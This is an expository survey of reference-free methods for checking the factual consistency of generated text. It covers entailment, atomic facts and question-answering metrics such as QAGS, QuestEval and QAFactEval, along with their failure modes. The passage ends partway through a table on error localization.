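# Checking the factual consistency of generated text without reference answers: question-answering and atomic-fact methods, and where they fail

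## What factual consistency means and what a checker compares

A text is factually consistent when its source supports every statement in it. The source can be a single document, such as a news article that a program has summarized, or a collection as large as Wikipedia. Language models often produce statements with no basis in any source, an error that researchers call hallucination. A factual consistency checker is a program that looks for such statements. Developers use checkers to compare models, filter training data and hold back faulty output. People can do the same work, but it is expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) spent about four dollars on human annotation for each short machine-written biography that they checked against Wikipedia.

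### Consistency and truth

*TRUE* (2022), a comparison of twelve checking methods on eleven sets of human-labeled texts, counts a text as factually consistent only if all its factual information agrees with the factual information in the source, regardless of what is true in the real world. The definition does not cover opinions or small talk. It is this strict so that judges can rely on the source alone, rather than on what they know and believe about the world.

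Under this definition, a true sentence can be inconsistent. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary of an article about a Japanese spacecraft that landed on an asteroid. The summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu, but it is inconsistent because the name appears nowhere in the article. If the summary had named Bennu, a different asteroid, it would have been wrong as well as unsupported, but a checker that uses only the article has no basis for treating the two names differently.

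A false sentence can also pass a consistency check. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the document says the Games took place, the false answer "Mars" is consistent with the document and the true answer "Paris" is not.

Language models used as checkers have trouble separating whether a detail is true from whether the source supports it. Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested four large models from 2024, and the errors that all four missed most often were details that, like Ryugu, were true but absent from the source. When annotators replaced such details with similar but wrong ones, the checker caught 88.1 percent of the replacements. The most likely explanation is that the models were partly checking the text against facts learned in training.

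Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) argued against the strict definition in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They held that a summary may draw on background knowledge, as a good sports report does, if the result is factual. But their annotators judged over 90 percent of the best system's hallucinations to be wrong, so treating unsupported details as false was reasonable for summarizers of that period. It is probably less reasonable for models with more background knowledge, which add more true details that the source doesn't contain.

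People disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and a model that answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher would count that answer as an error, but a researcher who works on open questions would not. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation state its reference world and its rule for resolving conflicts. For factual consistency, the reference world is the source alone, and outside knowledge never overrides it. However, their definition counts a text as hallucinating only if at least one claim is false and puts "unknown" claims in a separate category, while a consistency checker treats a claim the source doesn't address as unsupported.

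### What "reference-free" means

For years, the standard way to grade machine-written text was to count the words it shares with a gold reference, which is an answer that a person wrote for the same task. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, counts shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs. The score is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the summary's n-grams that occur in the reference and the fraction of the reference's n-grams that occur in the summary.

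*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020), which introduced the question-and-answer metric QAGS, illustrates the weakness with the sentence "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and its negation, which differs only by an added "not". If the original is the reference and the negation is the machine's output, all seven words of the reference appear among the eight words of the output, so ROUGE-1 is 2 × 7 / (7 + 8), or 0.93. Five word pairs match, out of six in the reference and seven in the output, so ROUGE-2 is 0.77. An accurate paraphrase such as "My article is under way in Vancouver" scores only 0.43 on ROUGE-1 and 0.17 on ROUGE-2. The contradiction scores higher because ROUGE gives every word equal weight, and "not" is only one word in eight.

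Measuring word overlap with the source instead of a gold reference would not help, because a negated sentence overlaps with the source just as much. Swapping who did what causes the same problem. In an example from *TRUE*, the original sentence says that Tommy Lee produced some tracks and Michael Beinhorn played drums on them. The faulty paraphrase swaps their roles but keeps nearly every word.

Wang and colleagues found that ROUGE-2 scores correlate only weakly with human ratings of consistency. The correlation was 0.18 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.09 on XSum, a collection of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles (1 would be perfect agreement). For answers to questions, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that ROUGE scores vary with the length of an answer, fail to credit paraphrases and rise with accidental word matches.

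Gold references can also contain claims that the source does not support, a problem that better word matching would not fix. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators examine 500 journalist-written BBC summaries. In 76.9 percent of them, all three annotators marked at least one word as hallucinated. The journalists had included things they knew that were not in the rest of the article. A model that imitates such references perfectly will produce unsupported statements and still score highly.

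A reference-free method does not use a gold reference, but it usually still needs a source, so the name can mislead. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes VeriScore, a metric for long answers, as reference-free, although VeriScore checks each claim against retrieved evidence. A few methods use no source either, including one that Min and colleagues used as a baseline.

Maynez and colleagues point out that anyone can game a reference-free consistency measure by copying, because the first sentence of an article is always consistent with the article. A useless summary can therefore get a perfect score, and they advised pairing the measure with a reference-based one.

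### Supplied documents and open knowledge

Checkers work in two settings. In the first, the model is given a source before it writes, such as the article it will summarize or documents retrieved by a search system. In the second, the model answers without source documents, and the checker has to find evidence afterwards, in Wikipedia for a biography or on the web for a long answer on any subject.

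*MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small, efficient checking model, treats both settings as one operation. A function M takes a document D and a claim c and returns 1 if the document supports the claim and 0 if it does not. With several documents, the claim counts as supported if M returns 1 for at least one of them. This assumes that a single document is enough to establish a claim.

When generated text is checked against open knowledge rather than a supplied document, someone has to choose the source, and the choice affects the verdicts. Min and colleagues state explicitly that they measure support by a given knowledge source, not universal truth. One biography in their data credited the actor Kang Ji-hwan with donations to charity. His Wikipedia page doesn't mention any, so the statement counts as unsupported, though it may well be true.

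In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) measured how much the results depend on the choice of source. They compared models trained with five methods meant to improve factuality, and checked the claims in the models' biographies twice, once against web search results and once against the subject's Wikipedia article. For the models that wrote at length, checking against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered the share of supported claims by about twenty percentage points and changed the ranking. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. An "unsupported" claim in this setting is one for which the checker found no support in the source it searched, and it may still be true.

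### Kinds of error

The oldest division is between intrinsic errors, which contradict the source, and extrinsic errors, which add to it. Liu and colleagues give an example of an intrinsic error in which an article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations, but the summary says the company exceeded them. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates extrinsic errors with a report on an Italian earthquake and a summary that adds that at least seven people died.

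It is not always clear whether a claim contradicts the source or is merely unsupported by it. The earthquake report also says there were no immediate reports of injuries, so a reader could fairly call the seven deaths a contradiction. Maynez and colleagues, who applied the terms to summaries, instead classified errors by where the material came from. One summary in their study calls Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, while the article names him only as a likely candidate. They class this as intrinsic because the summary misuses something in the article, though nothing in the article rules it out.

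In recent work, Bang and colleagues redefine an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses the term similarly. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) links such shifts in meaning to the move from specific tasks to open-ended writing. The older sense is the relevant one for a consistency checker, because the checker is given a source and has no access to training data.

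*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) gives a finer scheme. FRANK is a set of 2,250 machine-written summaries in which annotators labeled each sentence and named the type of any error. The examples below refer to a short passage with this content: the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak; scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA, then identify possible vaccines, then show successful trials; scientists consider a COVID-19 vaccine unlikely this year, although trials have begun.

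| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The verb or the relation it expresses | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." |
| Entity | Who or what takes part | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Coreference | A pronoun with a wrong or missing antecedent | "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely", with nobody for "they" to refer to |
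| Link between statements | Order or cause | Scientists show successful trials and then sequence the DNA. |
| Out of article | Information that the source lacks | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." |
| Grammar | The sentence has no clear meaning | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

The out-of-article type corresponds to extrinsic error. Annotators labeled only about 1 percent of errors "other", which suggests that the scheme covers nearly all the errors they found. Entity and coreference errors were the most frequent in the longer CNN and Daily Mail summaries. In the XSum summaries, the most frequent were out-of-article and entity errors; these summaries are one sentence long, so they cannot contain errors between sentences. All the summarizers date from 2020 or earlier, so these proportions are a poor guide to current models.

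The categories are still useful because errors in different categories require a checker to consider different amounts of text at once. A checker can find a wrong year within a single short statement. In the link error above, both activities appear in the source and only their order is wrong, so a checker that tests each activity separately will miss the error.

### Entailment

Many checkers are based on entailment. One text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, if a person who reads the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true. Entailment is looser than logical proof, and it may not hold in reverse. "A magnitude-4.8 quake struck near Lucca" entails "there was an earthquake in Italy", but the second sentence does not entail the first. Huang and colleagues describe a consistent summary as one that its source entails.

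Models for this task usually choose among three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral, where neutral means that the premise neither supports nor contradicts the claim. By Huang and colleagues' definitions, an intrinsic error is a contradiction and an extrinsic error is neutral. Consistency checking normally reduces the three labels to two. *TRUE* counts both contradicted and neutral texts as inconsistent, and *MiniCheck* maps both labels to "unsupported", noting that contradictions are rare in its test data. Merging the labels avoids arguments like the one over the earthquake deaths, but it also gives the same label to a summary that contradicts its source and one that adds a harmless detail, which a user might want to tell apart.

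"Most likely true" also leaves room for judgment. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President without connecting the two. A journalist's summary uses the phrase "President Obama". Almost any reader would make that inference, but it relies on knowledge from outside the article, and Maynez and colleagues count the phrase as an intrinsic hallucination.

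### The four steps most checkers share

An example from *MiniCheck* shows how these parts work together. In a broadcast transcript, one speaker says that airlines will call weather and labor problems factors outside their control. Another speaker, Trippler, accepts that excuse for weather but not for labor. A machine-written summary states that some airlines consider both factors beyond their control and that experts disagree. A typical checker would proceed as follows.

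1. Choose the units. The checker divides the text into claims, which may be whole sentences, question-and-answer pairs or atomic facts, short statements that carry one piece of information each. The airline sentence yields four atomic facts: what airlines argue about weather, what they argue about labor, and the experts' disagreement on each.
2. Find evidence. With a supplied document this means the document itself or the relevant passages in it. With open knowledge it means a search.
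3. Judge each unit. A verifier, the model that compares a claim with the evidence, returns a verdict of supported or unsupported. Three of the four facts pass. The claim that experts disagree about weather fails, because Trippler conceded that point.
4. Combine the verdicts. Under a strict rule one unsupported claim makes the whole text inconsistent. Under a mean rule the sentence scores 0.75.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, observe that evaluators of long answers generally decompose, search and verify in this way. The number of judgments grows quickly. By the count in *MiniCheck*, a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 atomic facts, so checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 separate judgments.

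Newer systems merge or reorganize the steps to save effort. VeriFastScore, a faster successor to VeriScore, extracts and verifies claims in roughly a single pass of one model. EAVer groups related claims and reuses evidence, so it needs about 3 searches per answer, while the earlier systems in the same comparison needed 16 to 107. Peisakhovsky and colleagues eliminated the separate steps by prompting a language model to read the source and summary together and list the errors.

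When the steps do run in sequence, errors in one affect the next. A claim that the first step drops never receives a verdict, and even a perfect verifier will mark a well-founded claim as unsupported if the search returns the wrong page.

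## How question-and-answer metrics score a text

One family of metrics checks a text using question-and-answer pairs. A program generates questions about the text, answers them from the source, and compares those answers with the ones in the text. If the text is consistent with the source, the answers should match.

Before 2020, researchers used questions to measure whether a summary covered the important content of an article, usually by hiding a name in a sentence and having a model fill the gap. In 2020 two groups adapted the idea to find unsupported statements, generating questions from the summary and answering them from the article. Their metrics used a separate small model for each step. Large language models can now do all the steps, but the procedure has changed little.

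### The pipeline, step by step

*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example in which the source is "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and the summary is "The Knicks beat the Bucks."

1. Select answers. A parser marks spans of the summary that could answer a question, usually names and noun phrases. Here it picks "the Bucks".
2. Generate questions. A model receives the span and its sentence and writes a question that the span answers: "Who did the Knicks beat?"
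3. Filter the questions. An answering model tries each question on the summary itself. If it finds no answer there, the question is probably faulty and the program discards it. Here it finds "the Bucks", so the question stays.
4. Answer from the source. The answering model reads the source and returns "the Rockets". Most versions can also report that the source contains no answer.
5. Compare the answers. A similarity measure gives a number from 0 to 1. In the example, "the Bucks" and "the Rockets" score 0.20.
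6. Average the scores of all the questions.

With only one question, the summary scores 0.20, which is low enough to flag it. But the summary also contains the noun phrase "the Knicks", and a natural question for it is "Who beat the Bucks?" The source contains no answer. If the answering model marks the question as unanswerable, the question scores 0 and the average falls to 0.10. If the model has to give an answer, it will probably answer "the Knicks", which matches the summary perfectly and raises the average to 0.60, even though the summary is still wrong.

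### The formulas

Wang and colleagues define the consistency of a text Y with a source X as an expected value:

$$E_{Q \sim p(Q \mid Y)}\Big[\, D\big(p(A \mid Q, X),\; p(A \mid Q, Y)\big) \Big]$$

Here p(Q | Y) is the probability of each possible question Q about the text. The two terms inside D are the probabilities of each possible answer A, first from the source and then from the text, and D measures how similar these two sets of probabilities are. The expression is the average similarity over all possible questions, weighted by the probability of each question.

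Nobody can compute this average, because the number of possible questions is too large. A random sample of questions would give a noisy estimate, so metrics use a small set of the most probable questions and only the best answer to each. This gives a simpler formula, which Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) state in *QuestEval*. In slightly different notation, it is

$$\text{score}(X, Y) = \frac{1}{|G(Y)|} \sum_{(q,\,r)\, \in\, G(Y)} F_1\big(a(X, q),\; r\big)$$

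G(Y) is the set of question-and-answer pairs that pass the filter, r is the span that the program selected from the text, and a(X, q) is the source's answer to question q. F1 is calculated on the two answers in the same way as ROUGE-1, by dividing twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in both.

The formula gives every question equal weight, so a detail covered by five questions counts five times as much as a detail covered by one, regardless of how important each is to a reader.

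### QAGS

Wang and colleagues' metric, QAGS, follows the first formula closely. It selects 10 names and noun phrases from each summary and generates 10 candidate questions for each one. It removes duplicates, questions of fewer than three tokens and questions that the answering model cannot answer, then keeps the 20 most probable. The model answers these questions once from the article and once from the summary, and QAGS compares each pair of answers using F1.

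One of their examples is a faulty summary of a knife attack in London. The F1 scores in the last column are calculated from the answers, ignoring the word "a".

| Question | Answer from the article | Answer from the summary | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker have? | a large knife | a knife and a fire extinguisher | 0.33 |
| When did the attack take place? | Friday | Friday afternoon | 0.67 |
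| What is the attacker's name? | Usman Khan | Faisal Khan | 0.50 |
| Where did the attack take place? | Fishmongers' Hall | Cambridge University building | 0 |

The average is 0.38. The low score is right, but the wrong name gets half credit because the surname matches, and the harmless "afternoon" takes off a third of a point.

To test QAGS, Wang and colleagues collected human judgments of 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 239 XSum summaries. Three crowd workers judged whether each sentence in a summary was factually consistent with the article, and their majority vote decided the label. The summary's score was the share of its sentences labeled consistent.

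On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAGS scores had a correlation of 0.545 with the human scores (published as 54.5, because papers in this field often multiply correlations by 100). The best word-overlap metric, BLEU-1, reached 0.297, and ROUGE-2, one of the weaker ones, reached 0.177. On XSum, QAGS reached only 0.175, not far above ROUGE-1 at 0.132. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in human scores that a metric accounts for, so QAGS accounts for about 30 percent on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 3 percent on XSum.

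The human scores were unreliable. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.51 for the first set and 0.34 for XSum. Noise in the scores limits how strongly any metric can correlate with them, so the XSum result probably understates how well QAGS performs somewhat.

On XSum, unsupported details in the journalists' summaries, such as first names, made it hard for the workers to recognize errors. Wang and colleagues therefore added the journalist's summary to the top of each article, for both the workers and QAGS. This meant the metric was not strictly reference-free in that test, because a detail that appeared only in the reference summary counted as supported.

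Wang and colleagues also varied the number of questions and the answering model. More questions helped on the CNN and Daily Mail set, where the correlation was 0.412 with 10 questions, 0.545 with 20 and 0.579 with 50. A better answering model did not help. They tried three, with F1 scores of 76, 82 and 84 on a standard question-answering test. In the same order, the correlations were 0.552, 0.545 and 0.514 on CNN and Daily Mail, and 0.207, 0.175 and 0.181 on XSum. The weakest model did best on both sets, though differences this small may be noise.

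This is surprising, because the answering model made many mistakes. Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions from the XSum test by hand and found that the model had answered 32.5 percent of them wrongly from the article, but only 1.75 percent wrongly from the summary. For another 8 percent, both answers were correct but worded so differently that F1 missed the match. A likely explanation is that the standard test measures the wrong skill. It uses questions that people wrote about Wikipedia passages, while QAGS needs answers to machine-written questions about news articles, and some of those questions have no answer.

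### What FEQA, Q² and QuestEval changed

Durmus, He and Diab (2020) developed *FEQA* at the same time as QAGS. FEQA compares the article's answer directly with the span it selected at the start, as in the second formula, instead of answering each question again from the summary. They trained the question generator to make small grammatical changes to a statement, such as turning "Sally was born in 1958" into "When was Sally born?" If the article doesn't answer a question, that question counts as a failure.

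FEQA's correlation with human judgments was 0.320 on CNN and Daily Mail sentences and 0.263 on XSum sentences. The first figure is much lower than QAGS's 0.545, but Durmus and colleagues used a harder test. They had removed every sentence that a summarizer copied whole from the article, and such sentences are easy to judge. On XSum, none of the word-overlap or entailment metrics they tried correlated significantly with the human judgments.

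In a manual check of 100 question-and-answer pairs, about 94 percent of the questions were sound, but the answering model responded correctly on only 78 percent. Most of its errors were inventing an answer when the article had none or reporting none when there was one. F1 also penalized correct answers for extra words, such as "the President of the United States Donald Trump" in place of "Donald Trump".

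*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) uses an entailment model to compare answers that are worded differently. For the question "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed?", F1 gives the answers "LA" and "Los Angeles" a score of 0 because they share no words. Q² attaches each answer to the question and tests whether the question with the source's answer entails the question with the generated text's answer. It scores entailment as 1 and contradiction as 0, and uses F1 for neutral cases. A question with no answer in the source scores 0.

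Honovich and colleagues designed Q² for chatbots that reply on the basis of a given passage, which required better filtering of questions. The program discards a question unless the answering model recovers the exact span from which the question was generated. It also discards questions about "I", "you", "my" or "your", to leave out opinions and small talk. In a random sample, this filtering left about 20 percent of replies with no valid question. For those, the program instead applies an entailment model to the whole reply.

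A question can reveal an error that word overlap would miss. In an example from the Q² paper, the source describes the giant panda as a "conservation reliant vulnerable species", and a chatbot said that pandas are reliant on vulnerable species. All the important words in the reply are in the source. Q² generated the question "What are they reliant on?", found the answer "conservation" in the source, and scored the reply 0 on that question.

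On a set with equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent replies, Q² classified 77.3 percent correctly. Accuracy was 73.1 percent with F1 in place of the entailment comparison, and 65.3 percent with an entailment model alone. Q² caught 86.7 percent of the inconsistent replies but also rejected about a third of the consistent ones.

QuestEval added questions in the other direction. Besides generating questions from the summary and answering them from the source, which measures factual precision, the program generates questions from the source and tries to answer them from the summary. This measures recall, the share of the important facts that the summary contains:

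$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{q} W(q)\,\big(1 - u(q)\big)}{\sum_{q} W(q)}$$

The sum runs over the questions from the source, u(q) is the probability that the summary has no answer to question q, and W(q) is the question's importance. Scialom and colleagues used existing human summaries to train a model to estimate importance, counting a question as important if the human summary answered it. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

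The recall half of QuestEval checks whether the summary offers an answer, not whether the answer is correct, so it adds little to a consistency check. On SummEval, a set of human-rated news summaries, precision alone correlated with the consistency ratings at 0.465, compared with 0.420 for the full metric. On the XSum summaries from the QAGS study, the correlations were 0.327 and 0.290. The full metric was better at predicting whether people found a summary relevant, so QuestEval is more useful for measuring overall quality than for checking consistency.

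Scialom and colleagues improved QuestEval's results on consistency by adding questions paired with unrelated passages to the answering model's training data, so that the model would learn to recognize when a text has no answer. Without this training, results for the version with equal question weights fell from 0.437 to 0.425 on SummEval and from 0.304 to 0.285 on XSum.

### Which components matter

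These metrics differed in several ways at once, so it was hard to tell which choices mattered. To find out, Fabbri and colleagues identified the best combination of components, which they called QAFactEval, and then changed one component at a time. They used data from SummaC, a benchmark that combines six sets of human-labeled summaries, and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of two percentages: consistent summaries labeled correctly and inconsistent summaries labeled correctly. The full metric scored 77.5 on the validation data, compared with 50 for guessing.

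| Component | Best choice | Worst alternative | Score with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer spans | Noun phrases | Named entities only | 66.4 |
| Question generator | Large model trained to turn statements into questions | Smaller model trained on Wikipedia questions | 67.0 |
| Answering model | Electra-large | UnifiedQA-base | 75.7 |
| Answer comparison | Model trained on human ratings of answers | Exact match | 68.4 |
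| Question filter and penalty for unanswerable questions | Both | Neither | 67.4 |

Selecting only named entities worked badly because the benchmark's summaries contained just three on average, while the other methods of selecting spans found more than ten. Fewer spans produce fewer questions, and an error that no question tests cannot lower the score.

The best question generator produced clumsy questions. Its question for a summary about the football pundit Paul Merson included the phrase "not happy with to the England squad last week". The answering model found the right phrase in the article, "Townsend's call-up", for a score of 1. A different generator produced the more natural "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", and the answering model returned "he shouldn't have been in the squad", for a score of 0.30. The clumsy question worked better because it kept more of the summary's words,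 which helped the answering model find the right place in the article.

Changing the answering model lowered performance by at most 1.8 points, which fits the QAGS result. But Fabbri and colleagues always used Electra-large to decide whether a question had an answer in the source, and varied only the model that answered the remaining questions. The experiment therefore shows that the exact answer matters little once a good model has made that decision, which itself turned out to be important.

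When the source has no answer to a question, QAFactEval gives the question 0. Without this penalty, the metric's score fell from 77.5 to 72.1, because a model that has to answer will often return a phrase that occurs in both texts even though the contexts differ, as in the Knicks example. A version of the metric that checked only whether each question had an answer in the source scored 73.3, higher than the 71.7 from comparing the answers by F1.

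The penalty also produces false alarms. One article reported that the band Twisted Sister would perform two shows, and a summary correctly repeated this. The answering model classified "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable, so the statement scored 0. If the model had been forced to answer, it would have output "Twisted Sister" and the statement would have scored 0.80.

On SummaC's test data, QAFactEval scored 77.8 and QuestEval, the best earlier question-based metric, scored 68.2. Fabbri and colleagues report this 9.6-point difference as a 14 percent improvement, which is a relative figure. Part of the improvement probably comes from leaving out QuestEval's recall questions. QAFactEval led the best entailment-based metric, which scored 75.7, by only about two points. On one of the benchmark's XSum datasets, QAFactEval scored 63.1, which is not much better than guessing.

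Fabbri and colleagues then combined QAFactEval with an entailment model that scores how well the source supports each summary sentence. The combination scored 78.3 after training on artificial errors, a gain of half a point, and 79.5 after tuning on human labels from each dataset. Tuning either metric alone on the same labels brought no improvement, so the two probably catch somewhat different errors.

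All these metrics were slow for their time. *Just ClozE!* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured 1.96 seconds per summary for QAFactEval and 4.37 for QuestEval, against 0.06 to 0.19 for two entailment-based metrics. The paper's own metric, ClozE, skips question generation. It blanks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and one model fills the gaps from the article. The most accurate version took 0.23 seconds. On the summaries from the QAGS study, its correlation with human scores was 0.66 for CNN and Daily Mail and 0.29 for XSum, compared with 0.72 and 0.49 for QAFactEval.

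Li and colleagues' comparison also suggests that a metric's results depend heavily on its implementation. They had trouble running the original QAGS code and used another group's version, which reached only 0.23 on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries for which Wang and colleagues had reported 0.545.

### Language models that ask and answer

A large language model can write the questions and answer them from instructions alone, with no special training. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *LongSumEval*, a system for checking summaries of long documents. The model reads the summary and writes 4 to 10 questions with answers, including "how" and "why" questions that the older generators rarely produced. It then answers the same questions from the document, or returns "unanswerable". The score is an average with a cutoff:

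$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \cdot \mathbb{1}[\,s_i > 0.6\,]$$

Here n is the number of questions and s is the similarity of the two answers to a question. The last factor is 1 if s exceeds 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so weak matches add nothing to the score. In the London example, "Faisal Khan" would no longer get half credit, and the summary's score would fall from 0.38 to 0.17.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the system with two openly available models, the larger of which has 32 billion parameters. They measured its agreement with human judgments using Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical. With the larger model and exact or partial matching of answers, the system reached 0.683 on SummEval, compared with 0.567 for QuestEval. On the XSum summaries from the QAGS study, it reached 0.203, compared with 0.182 for QuestEval. On long government reports, it reached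 0.030, and no method of comparing answers gave a statistically significant result there.

The gap between SummEval and XSum is probably due partly to a difference in task. The SummEval figures are consistent with ranking 16 summarization systems by their average scores, and averaging tends to cancel out errors on single summaries. The XSum summaries all come from one system, so the metric has to rank individual summaries, which it does only slightly better than QuestEval did five years earlier.

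Comparing answers remains a weak point. Word overlap worked better than cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of the answers' meanings. Switching to cosine similarity reduced tau from 0.683 to 0.333 on SummEval and to almost zero on XSum. This may be because such representations place similar things close together, and a wrong answer is often similar to the right one, as with two basketball teams, the Bucks and the Rockets. QAFactEval's learned comparison avoided this problem because it was trained on human ratings of right and wrong answers.

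Three people also assessed the questions and answers that the larger model produced. They judged 98 percent of the questions answerable from the document and 99 percent of the substantive answers consistent with it, much better than Wang and colleagues found for QAGS. But when the model reported that there was no answer, it was wrong 12.5 percent of the time. The raters judged that only 60 percent of the question sets covered all the key points a summary should address. Coverage is likely to be a greater problem for long summaries, because the system writes at most ten questions about each one, even in the government-report set, where summaries are almost eight times as long as those in SummEval.

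Nguyen and colleagues also correct summaries by giving the summarizer each failed question with the document's answer and having it revise the summary. For patent summaries that started with low consistency, the average score rose from 0.58 to 0.86. But they used the same metric to select the summaries, generate the corrections and score the results, so the true improvement may be smaller.

In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025) used yes-or-no questions to avoid comparing phrases. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write questions about each summary together with an answer key, then answer each question once from the article and once from the summary with "yes", "no" or "unknown". Matching answers count as consistent. If the article's answer is "unknown" and the summary's is not, the statement counts as a hallucination.

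They also measured the checker's reliability without human labels. A summary is always consistent with itself, so the answers from the summary should match the answer key every time. The average match was only 0.83 to 0.87, depending on which system wrote the summaries. Formatting may explain some of the shortfall, because a summary scored zero if the model skipped a question or garbled the key. But summaries made up of sentences copied from the article, which should have scored 1 for consistency, also averaged just 0.80. The seven summarizers in the study scored between 0.79 and 0.83, so the differences between them were smaller than the checker's own error.

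GPT-3.5-Turbo was already old in 2025, and Gilhuly and Shahzad expected a stronger model to do better. They also had GPT-3.5-Turbo list the facts in each summary and judge each one directly, without questions. When it judged the facts against the summary they came from, it accepted 87 to 94 percent of them. Gilhuly and Shahzad suggest that listing facts is easier for a model than writing questions that cover everything, because it requires less rewriting of the text.

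## Which errors question-and-answer metrics miss or misplace

A question-and-answer metric scores each phrase its questions cover, then averages the scores. A low score for a phrase should therefore show which words the source does not support. Researchers call this localization. Developers had already built tools for correcting summaries on these scores when Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) ran the first systematic test of how well the scores locate errors, in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*. They found that the metrics often detect that a summary has an error but flag the wrong words.

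### The localization test

Kamoi and colleagues tested QAFactEval and the half of QuestEval that generates questions from the summary. They used two collections of summaries in which annotators had labeled every token (a word or punctuation mark) as supported or unsupported. They took 300 summaries from CLIFF, which contains summaries of CNN, Daily Mail and XSum articles written by BART and PEGASUS, two summarization models from 2020. The other 46 came from GD21, which contains XSum summaries written only by BART.

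The metrics generate questions only about noun phrases and names, so Kamoi and colleagues converted the token labels into labels for those phrases, marking a phrase as unsupported if any of its tokens was. For each metric, they chose the cutoff score that worked best on separate validation data.

They compared the metrics with two other methods. One was word matching, which flags any noun, number, adjective or pronoun in a summary that does not occur in the article. The other was DAE, a model trained to check whether the article supports each grammatical link between two words in the summary. The table gives F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged phrases that are unsupported) and recall (the share of unsupported phrases that are flagged). It covers only the phrases that both metrics classified.

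| Method | GD21 (XSum) | CLIFF (CNN and Daily Mail) | CLIFF (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Flagging every phrase (calculated) | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

Word matching beat both metrics on all three sets, although its lead over QAFactEval on the small GD21 set was not statistically significant. The last row is calculated from the share of unsupported phrases in each set (9.9, 1.9 and 28.1 percent). It is approximate because those shares include phrases that the metrics skipped, but it still suggests that QuestEval was hardly better at locating errors than a program that flags every phrase.

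Word matching cannot detect swapped names, so it is not a good general checker. It probably did well here because many errors, especially in XSum summaries, were details whose words appear nowhere in the article. Those should be the easiest errors to locate, yet the question-based metrics still did worse than word matching.

When the task was to detect whether a whole summary contained an error, however, both metrics did better than word matching and DAE on GD21 and about as well on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. They did worse only on CLIFF's XSum summaries.

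### How a question copies an error

One summary in the study reads, "For the past 15 years, I have been collecting matchbox labels." The article supports the matchbox labels but not the 15 years. To check "matchbox labels", the program generates the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article doesn't mention anyone collecting anything for 15 years, so an accurate answering model returns no answer. The metric then gives "matchbox labels" a low score, even though that part of the summary is correct.

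Kamoi and colleagues call this an inherited error and distinguish it from mistakes that the question generator introduces, such as changing "I" to "they". A better generator would introduce fewer mistakes, but it would still copy the 15 years because it has only the summary as input and cannot identify which details are false.

The questions often inherited errors from the summaries. In CLIFF's inconsistent XSum summaries, 93.1 percent of QAFactEval's questions contained at least one token from an extrinsic error, and another 6.0 percent contained tokens from intrinsic errors only. QuestEval copied fewer errors because its questions are shorter; QAFactEval's are about one and a half times as long. The first two rows of the next table combine both kinds of error, and the other rows show how often the metrics accepted supported phrases. All figures are percentages.

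| | GD21 (XSum) | CLIFF (CNN and Daily Mail) | CLIFF (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about inconsistent summaries that copy an error: QAFactEval | 88.0 | 45.3 | 99.1 |
| The same: QuestEval | 44.9 | 26.4 | 48.4 |
| Supported phrases accepted when the question copies no error: QAFactEval | 29.3 | 92.8 | 65.4 |
| The same: QuestEval | 15.5 | 98.7 | 56.0 |
| Supported phrases accepted when the question copies an extrinsic error: QAFactEval | 7.7 | 65.4 | 63.8 |
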